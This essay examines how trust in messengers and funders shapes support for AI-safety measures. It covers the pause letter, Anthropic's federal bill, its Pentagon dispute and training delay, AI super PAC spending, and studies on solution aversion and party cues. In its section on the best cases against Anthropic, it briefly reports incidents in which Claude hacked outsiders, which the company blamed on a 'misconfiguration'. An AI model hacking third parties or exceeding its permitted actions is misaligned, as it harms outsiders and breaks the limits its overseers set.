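Trust in the people proposing a measure matters more when the measure would give them power. Supporting a law that makes companies report accidents requires little trust in whoever proposed it. Supporting what the blogger Scott Alexander calls "plan C" requires much more. Under that plan, the more careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can, then use the lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is functionally the same as an openly nationalistic race, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". Someone with mild doubts about Anthropic could support a reporting law that its lobbyists wrote, but the same doubts might be enough reason to reject plan C.

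Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, which leaked in October 2026, falls in between. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that it seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block a company's systems. Readers can check that objection against the text, using Anthropic's interest only as a guide to where to look. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices and that it didn't include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it is asking for, and he found the terms unacceptable.

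### The researchers cited in the pause letter

The pause letter of March 2023 cited 12 pieces of research. Within days, four of the researchers it cited had criticised the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Three of them, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, had co-written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

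In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and colleagues (2023) agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks on AI output, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and distracted people from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking data. They wanted regulation that enforces transparency and holds the builders of AI systems accountable.

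Some of the researchers' objections would apply whoever had written the letter. Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and the complaint about exploited workers concerns something the letter leaves out. Other objections concern the letter's source. The joint statement describes the institute as longtermist, meaning that it gives great weight to the far future, and Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. This may explain why the drafters chose those priorities, but it doesn't show that the priorities are wrong.

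The Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk had also left OpenAI on bad terms, and some people suspected he wanted to slow it down. Tegmark called the idea "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

A suspicion about motives can often be restated as a claim about effects, which is easier to test. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post, grants that the pause letter is right about several risks, including loss of control, but argues that a pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 would let OpenAI's competitors catch up. If so, that is a drawback of the pause even if every signatory meant well.

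The fourth critic, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, thought it was "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter that warned of propaganda, given reports that misinformation had increased on Twitter after he bought it. She was accusing him of hypocrisy, and she plainly agreed that misinformation was a danger. She disagreed with the letter's emphasis, because she had argued in her own research that present-day AI could already make nuclear war and other existential threats worse.

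Tegmark answered that citing someone only means claiming that they endorse "that sentence". Academics do treat citations this way, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom the letter also cited, stood by its contents. But readers of a public letter could easily mistake a list of respected researchers for a list of supporters. The researchers hadn't signed the letter, so they had no signatures to withdraw and could correct that impression only by objecting in public.

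### Effective altruism before and after FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was for a time the best-known donor in effective altruism. His Future Fund paid for AI safety work among other causes, and FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic. The exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

Anthropic had older and closer ties to the movement than that investment. *A guide to the AI tribes* describes several that ran through Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario. Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the funder's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Dustin Moskovitz, who supplies most of the funder's money, was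 a major early investor in Anthropic.

Before the collapse, people in this circle were open about such ties. When Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. But in 2025, Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism and didn't identify with the term. Critics brought up her marriage and her brother's early signing of the movement's pledge to give away a tenth of one's income. *A guide to the AI tribes* also describes the connections as clear even though Anthropic tries to downplay them.

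Daniela Amodei's answer may have been sincere, since people can marry into a movement and share many of its beliefs without wanting its label. But for somebody deciding how far to trust Anthropic, whether she identifies with effective altruism matters less than whether the movement's funders and leaders have influence at the company.

Leaders of effective altruism also distanced themselves from Bankman-Fried. The Future Fund's staff resigned as FTX was failing and condemned any deception by FTX's leaders. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money to give away, wrote that Bankman-Fried had abandoned the movement's principles if he had misused customers' funds. Time magazine later reported that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned some of the movement's leaders about him years earlier.

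That report is a good reason to put less weight on those leaders' judgement of people, including the AI executives they vouch for. The fraud has no bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligence, although some critics treated concern about AI as discredited along with its donor. Many of the scientists who later signed the extinction statement had no connection with FTX.

### Backing a rival's limits on military use

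In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow the US military to use its AI for "all lawful use". Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of two competitors, Google and OpenAI, then signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own bosses to refuse the same two uses. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google and about half of them anonymous. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported close to a thousand.

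The letter was partly meant to create common knowledge. It accuses the government of telling each company that the others will give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

The employees could back the two limits without approving of Anthropic in general, because any company could adopt them. Some of them then came closer to supporting Anthropic itself. Anthropic sued after the government cancelled its contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk". *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in the company's support. They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing a leading American company would damage the country's competitiveness, a warning that someone could accept even if they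 thought Anthropic was wrong about both limits.

Meanwhile, their chief executives were attacking each other. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, and Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Altman had told his staff that OpenAI would keep the same limits as Anthropic, but Nolan writes that it seemingly agreed to terms Anthropic had rejected. If so, the letter failed at OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics there, resigned over the deal.

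Other groups used Anthropic's stand to support wider demands. One statement by tech workers, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, also asked Google, Microsoft and Amazon to disclose their contracts with immigration agencies. More than 560 Google employees later urged their chief executive to refuse all classified military work, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They argued that harmful uses could otherwise happen without employees knowing. Anthropic had refused only two uses, so a person could back its position and reject both demands.

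### The best cases for and against Anthropic

Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a company at the frontier can show that careful development is possible and so put pressure on the rest of the industry to copy it, which he calls a "race to the top". When Calvin listed nine criticisms of the company in October 2026, Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost it money. His examples include supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, filtering out dangerous biology, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and the clash with the Pentagon. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

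*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but gives six arguments in its favour. One is that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices, and another is that commercial success gives the company influence over policy.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley put numbers on the argument. If AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60% when somebody else does, then Anthropic stopping alone lowers the chance by 20 points. That conclusion assumes no other company follows. If a halt by every company would raise the chance to 95%, stopping for good would be worthwhile as long as the others were more than 57% likely to follow.

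Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a less risky version of a unilateral pause, in which a company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody else stops. If a failed attempt lost Anthropic only two of its 80 points, a 12% chance of success would justify trying. The numbers are invented, but they show that the argument against stopping alone is much weaker when the company can start again.

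Critics of Anthropic argue that it also speeds up the race it wants to make safer. Calvin cites $500 billion of deals for computing power and a revised safety policy that no longer commits the company to slow down or stop, on its own if necessary, when it can't show that the risks are under control. He also points to a letter to Congress in which the company blamed a "misconfiguration" for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business, defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

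In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares of MIRI (posting as So8res) doesn't claim to know whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. He argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to "change the circumstances", and that Anthropic's leaders aren't doing everything they can.

Much of this dispute is about AI rather than Anthropic's character. Mowshowitz thinks the company looks good if careful engineering and good intentions can solve the problem, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they can't. By this reasoning, a person could believe everything Amodei says and still oppose his company, or distrust him and still prefer Anthropic to its rivals.

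### Responses to the November training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

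Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But his group's model suggests that the 14-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since research continues during it. The delay would matter more if Anthropic maintained it while AI research became automated, pushing back two later milestones by about two weeks and four weeks. Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a delay can use up much of a company's lead while giving everyone else very little time.

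Olle Häggström (2026) was far harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, the 14-day waits would delay it by a total of 84 days. He thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to avoid or delay doing so, whatever their competitors do. This is a moral rule, so it can't be refuted with RogerDearnaley's percentages, which only compare outcomes.

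Others asked whether the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered if Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and would have paused at this point anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This is mild evidence that investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, though shares move for many reasons.

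An outsider can't settle this by judging Amodei's sincerity. After some earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland supports it. With such evaluators, the public wouldn't need to trust Anthropic as much.

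### What money commits a recipient to

A grant usually requires the recipient to spend the money on an agreed purpose and report on it, but not to agree with the donor. But a group that needs the grant renewed has a reason not to offend the donor, even if the donor never asks for anything. The donor's problems can also harm the recipient. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed much of the effective altruism movement, agreed to return about $27 million to the FTX bankruptcy estate, although it had received the money before the fraud came to light.

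A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate its advertising with candidates. Candidates don't accept this help and can't refuse it, so the spending shows what the committee wants but not what a candidate has promised.

Two rival networks spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) is the source for the funders and most of the amounts below. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) is the source for Amodei's gift and the restriction on Anthropic's gift. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) is the source for the Colorado result.

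| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main funders | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, through a linked nonprofit that can't use the money on elections; Amodei ($1 million) |
| New York primary, June | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |
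| A general election race | $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost | $600,000 against Gabe Evans in Colorado, who lost |

AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost even though Public First, which backed him, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, which wanted him defeated. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected the goal. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Bores thought all this money had drawn more attention to AI.

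The November results are even harder to interpret. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, but it was a good year for Democrats. Altman concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Both networks support candidates from both parties, so a donor can't fund either network's AI policy without also helping candidates from a party she may oppose. In addition to opposing Evans, a Republican, Public First's network spent $263,000 to help the Republican senator Pete Ricketts in his Nebraska primary, according to White. A Democrat who donated to the network because she wanted AI regulated would also have helped Ricketts.

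An executive's donation doesn't settle where the company stands either. OpenAI's president, Brockman, is among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, a network that wants to override state AI laws, yet in September OpenAI said it supported California's SB 813. Critics can reasonably ask OpenAI to explain this, but its engineers didn't choose how Brockman spends his money. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. If voters don't know who paid for a message, they can't consider the sponsor's interests when judging it.

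### Ways to keep a distance

| Device | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Tells readers whose view they are reading, or who pays the author | Readers may ignore it, and the interest remains |
| Restricted gift | Keeps a donor's money away from a use the donor rejects | It can free other money for that use |
| Recusal | Keeps a person with a stake out of a decision | It is impractical if the stake affects most decisions |
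| Resignation | Withdraws the person's labour and shows they will pay a price | It ends their influence inside, and the employer may dispute the reason |
| Public criticism | Lets a supporter of the goal reject a particular act | The target can ignore it, and a critic who needs the target's money may keep quiet |

*A guide to the AI tribes* opens with a useful disclaimer that its author's employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, "a major player in this story". Readers can then take extra care over the passages about that funder.

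A gift restricted to one purpose can still increase a group's spending on another. For example, a group with $10 million might plan to spend $4 million on research and $6 million on elections. If a donor gives it another $5 million for research only, the group can pay for all its research with the gift and spend its own $10 million on elections. The group would be obeying the restriction, but the gift would have increased its election spending by $4 million. To prevent this, the donor would have to require the group to spend as much of its own money on research as it had planned.

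Recusal suits a narrow conflict, such as when a grant officer's sister applies for a grant. It would have been difficult for a funder as close to Anthropic as Open Philanthropy was, because many large decisions about AI affect Anthropic or its competitors. Ending the tie is more thorough, though this is harder with family ties. Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz reportedly moved his stake, now worth over $500 million, into a separate nonprofit vehicle.

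Safety advocates disagree most about resignation. Some want employees who think their company is reckless to resign immediately and tell governments and the media why, a strategy known as SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Scott Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause but opposes concentrating on SURA. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue, and that resigning publicly obviously works.

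A resignation gets attention because it involves a sacrifice, but the employer can still offer its own interpretation. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, Amodei said in an interview that Coxon hadn't mainly been expressing concern about Anthropic. Soares recounts that Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. An employee who wants to avoid such a dispute can publish their reasons on the day they leave.

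Public criticism doesn't require anyone to leave an organisation, and it can be much more specific than a resignation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate", but strongly agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress and that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.

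## How the public links the risk to its remedies and its messengers

Someone can criticise Anthropic, oppose a particular bill and still think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Listeners may not separate these judgements. Some doubt that a problem is real because they dislike the proposed remedy, a reaction psychologists call solution aversion. Some judge a proposal by who supports it, and others judge a whole cause by the activists they have seen. Researchers have tested all three habits, but mostly on climate change, welfare and trade rather than AI.

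### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, asked why Republicans are so much more sceptical of climate science than Democrats are. They suspected that many Republicans object less to the science than to the remedies people usually attach to it.

Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, followed by a proposed policy. For some participants, the policy relied on a carbon tax or other regulation. For the rest, it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. Only 22% of the Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The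 policy made no difference to the Democrats' answers.

Liberals behaved similarly when they disliked the remedy. In an experiment about violent break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

Each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants, and the two percentages describe only the Republicans in one of them. If 160 people were split evenly between the two parties and two policies, each percentage would come from about 40 people. The 33-point gap would then have a margin of error of about 20 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 13 to 53 points. Campbell and Kay called for larger samples.

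The result also has more than one explanation. A Republican who sees a warming estimate beside a carbon tax may guess that a left-wing writer chose the estimate and trust it less, which would be a reaction to the messenger rather than the remedy. Others may have given a low answer to show that they disliked the tax, whatever they believed about the climate.

A much larger study suggests that short climate messages usually have modest effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Campbell, tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. A journal accepts the plan for a registered report before the researchers collect the data, so they can't pick the analysis that best supports their theory. Six of the ten messages increased belief in climate change, the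 best of them by about three percentage points. Republicans and Democrats mostly responded alike. Only 12 of 90 tests for a party difference were significant, and chance alone would produce four or five. No message increased donations to environmental causes, and the message that raised belief the most, which stressed the scientific consensus, reduced donations by about four points.

The two studies measured belief differently, so the three points aren't directly comparable with Campbell and Kay's 33. Still, the megastudy makes it seem unlikely that changing a paragraph about policy would normally change the minds of a third of a party. But a disliked remedy might put people off more than a good message wins them over.

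Other evidence fits solution aversion without testing it directly. Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025), in *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024 and found more support for adapting to a changing climate, for instance through stricter building codes, than for cutting emissions. On most measures, support for adaptation was higher still when the questions mentioned extreme weather without attributing it to human-caused climate change. The study doesn't show that a disliked remedy makes people doubt the problem.

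Even if solution aversion is strong, advocates may not be able to do much about it. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the solution aversion response to climate science* quotes the journalist Chris Mooney, who warned against assuming that praise for free-market green technology would make climate change less divisive. Participants in an experiment read about one policy, but in daily life they also hear about carbon taxes from other people. Someone who proposes audits of AI companies has the same difficulty if listeners already connect AI risk with a ban.

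### Party endorsements

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published the best-known experiment on endorsements in 2003. Liberal and conservative students read about one of two invented welfare programmes. The generous one paid a family with one child about $800 a month, and the harsh one paid $250. When the students didn't know who supported the programme, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the harsh one.

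Cohen told other students that one party in Congress supported the programme and the other opposed it. These students followed their party, and the programme's content made hardly any difference. Liberals supported a harsh welfare programme if Democrats did, and conservatives supported a generous one if Republicans did. Yet the students said that the programme's details had shaped their views and that their party's position had mattered little.

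Cohen's students had little information besides their party's position, since they were reading a short report about a programme that didn't exist. In experiments published in 2011, the political scientist John Bullock gave people much more detail about a policy, and the detail influenced them at least as much as their party's position did. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, used real news coverage instead of text written for an experiment, and found that most people barely changed their views on policy after learning where the parties stood.

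Other recent experiments have found larger effects. Ma and Miles (2025) varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical American trade deal. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the deal or the other party supported it. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarises an experiment for Politico in which the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill he endorsed. His opponents would give up roughly $33 a month in savings to resist a bill he endorsed.

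An endorsement probably matters most when people know little about the policy and have strong feelings about the endorser. Most people know little about AI safety laws. Few voters could say what a developer's safety framework contains, and in a survey in the United States, Germany and Italy, only 24% of people knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction.

Endorsements are less persuasive if people suspect that somebody paid for them. In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison ran three experiments in which some participants learned that their party had taken its position because interest groups and donors lobbied for it. Those participants were significantly less likely to follow their party. Voters could easily come across similar information about AI, given how much the AI super PACs spent on the 2026 elections.

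### The activist stereotype

People may also reject a cause because they don't want to resemble its supporters. In the main study of this, published in 2013, Nadia Bashir and colleagues asked 228 Americans to describe typical feminists and typical environmentalists. Most of the answers were unflattering. Participants described environmentalists, for instance, as hippies and tree-huggers.

In the final experiment, 140 Americans read the same article about climate change and sustainable living. A third learned that its author was a typical activist who held rallies outside chemical research laboratories. Another third learned that the author raised money through social events, and the rest learned nothing about the author. People who thought a typical activist had written the article felt less motivated to recycle or take other green steps than the other two groups did.

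This study was also small, with fewer than 50 people in each group, and it measured readiness to act, not belief in climate change. An off-putting activist might therefore stop people who share the goals of a group such as PauseAI from helping it, without changing how many people think AI is dangerous.

Later experiments suggest that activists' actions can also damage their cause. In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments on extreme protest tactics, such as blocking highways and vandalising property. People supported a movement less when its members used these tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less. The effect didn't depend much on participants' politics. It occurred partly because people identified less with the protesters, which is close to Bashir's explanation. An extreme group can also make a moderate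 one look more reasonable, so the whole movement may lose less support than these experiments imply.

### What American voters want done about AI

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 and made them choose between pairs of approaches to regulating AI. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents the results, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording.

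"Regulatory guardrails" would require companies to put safety and security measures in place for their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. "No regulation" would impose no new rules on companies and would hold users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research had proved that such systems would be safe, which makes it closer to what campaigners usually call a pause.

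| Choice offered | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails / no regulation | 78% / 8% | 82% / 7% | 77% / 9% | 74% / 8% |
| Guardrails / temporary ban | 66% / 21% | 64% / 26% | 69% / 18% | 66% / 19% |
| Temporary ban / no regulation | 63% / 17% | 73% / 11% | 56% / 24% | 60% / 17% |

Both sides of the argument over a ban could cite these results, because support depended on the alternative offered. Most voters chose the ban when the only alternative was no regulation, but only about a fifth chose it over guardrails. In a separate question that offered no alternative, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Support for banning local data centres similarly fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included rules on AI.

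These figures cover all voters, but they also limit what worried voters can have chosen. In the same survey, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Even if the other 16% all chose guardrails over the ban, 50% of the sample must have both agreed and chosen guardrails, which is about 60% of those who agreed. At most a quarter of those who agreed can have chosen the ban over guardrails, and at most a tenth can have chosen no regulation over guardrails.

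The question about losing control also combines the risk with a remedy, so a voter who thinks the danger is serious but wants Congress to stay out of it cannot answer accurately. If many Republicans disliked the remedy enough to deny the risk, they should have agreed at a much lower rate than Democrats, but 82% of Republicans agreed, compared with 87% of Democrats. This is slight evidence against strong solution aversion on AI so far. Asking half the sample about the risk without mentioning Congress would provide better evidence.

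Supporters of a ban could fairly object that the guardrails option assumes companies know how to stop AI from evading human control. The institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection, but these three questions included no argument against guardrails. Support was lower in some questions that did include opponents' arguments, at 65% for a formal safety review before release, 59% for government safety testing and 55% for working with other countries on shared standards.

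The institute also has an interest in the result. In *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, it describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation. Its participants came from online panels that people volunteer to join. The pollster YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023 and got similar results, but the institute commissioned that check.

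The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It used a panel based on random selection, which makes the survey more reliable than one using a panel of volunteers. 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said too much. These results support the institute's finding that most people want more rules. They don't test its finding that people prefer guardrails to a ban, because Annenberg didn't ask about a ban.

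Voters seem to want rules even after hearing the case against them. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey in which people were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for regulating AI in the United States.

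### Wanting rules without trusting the companies

People disagree more about who should write the rules than about having them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. But 54% thought the government should create them, and 53% thought companies should create a shared set together, so some must have chosen both.

In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 89% wanted companies to be required to publish their safety test results, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. But respondents were suspicious of the rules that AI companies have proposed for themselves, which 43% thought mainly served the companies and 9% thought mainly protected the public. A third didn't know enough to say.

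Many people can want regulation while distrusting companies that say they want it too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China. Support for regulating AI was higher among people who thought AI was risky, but it had no significant link with how much they trusted technology companies.

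Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, relied on either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. None of the proposals had a backer, so people with low trust in companies might still reject a bill that a company had endorsed.

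### Is AI dividing people by party?

In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans differ modestly over the risk from AI and sometimes more over the remedy. In a 2025 poll reported in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. The gap was somewhat wider on strict government regulation, which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported.

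The same pattern is clearer among politicians. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar harms and benefits from AI but disagreed more about policy. That disagreement shrank after the release of ChatGPT, as support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

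The gap between Democrats and Republicans also depends on what a question brings to mind. Democrats were only five points more likely than Republicans to prefer the AI Policy Institute's guardrails to no regulation. But in Annenberg's survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, a gap of 22 points. Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record while Donald Trump was president, so some of them may have been judging him.

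In the institute's survey, 49% of Republicans supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 33% opposed it. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reported that, given a choice between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, about six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently and about six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate.

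Opinion of AI companies has divided faster along party lines. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed them about equally well in the 2024 Axios Harris poll. By 2026 Republicans had become more favourable, while Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. This could complicate the politics of safety laws that OpenAI and Anthropic endorse, because Democrats are the voters most likely to want such laws and also the most likely to distrust the companies backing them.

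Republican leaders haven't given their voters a single position to follow. Trump wants to override state AI laws, while Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposes that and tried to pass an AI bill of rights. Dean Ball told Politico (*Poll*, 2026) that Republican voters were mostly "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". If the party's leaders later agreed on a position, Cohen's experiment suggests many of those voters would follow it, but Skytte's suggests most would barely change their minds.

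### Four sets of beliefs about who gains and loses

One study did find people's beliefs about AI lining up with their politics as early as 2023. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what AI would do to jobs, wages and prices. They then used a statistical method called latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people who tend to give the same combination of answers. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, describes the four types they found:

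- **Complementers** think AI will make workers more capable.
- **Substituters** think AI will replace workers.
- **Skeptics** doubt that AI will have the effects people promise.
- **Uncertains** don't know what it will do.

The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* reports that people who think AI complements human labour favour helping workers adapt, for example through retraining and insurance against lower wages. People who think AI replaces human labour are more likely to want taxes on automation, limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues found that these beliefs divided voters along existing party lines, and warn that politicians could easily exploit the division.

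The study is about the economy, though, not catastrophe. A Substituter may want strict regulation to protect jobs without having thought about losing control of AI, and a Complementer may worry about extinction. The beliefs may also have changed since 2023. Dolan (2026) points out in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that using AI could soften some people's fears and confirm others'. Magistro plans to repeat a short version of the survey four times over 18 months.

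### Does political talk make the division worse?

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what happens when a politician takes a side. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, and the rest read none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two.

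Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that figure by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology.

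The researchers also invited participants to sign a real petition on Change.org. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by 3 and 3.5 points, and the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy preferences.

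Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less likely to mobilise. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because the pessimistic statement, the one most like a campaign for regulation, didn't reduce mobilisation. They also varied what the politician said but not the politician's party. Opinion on AI could still polarise if Democrats and Republicans started giving voters opposite messages. Like the four-types study, the experiment was about work and the economy.

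### The missing test of endorsements

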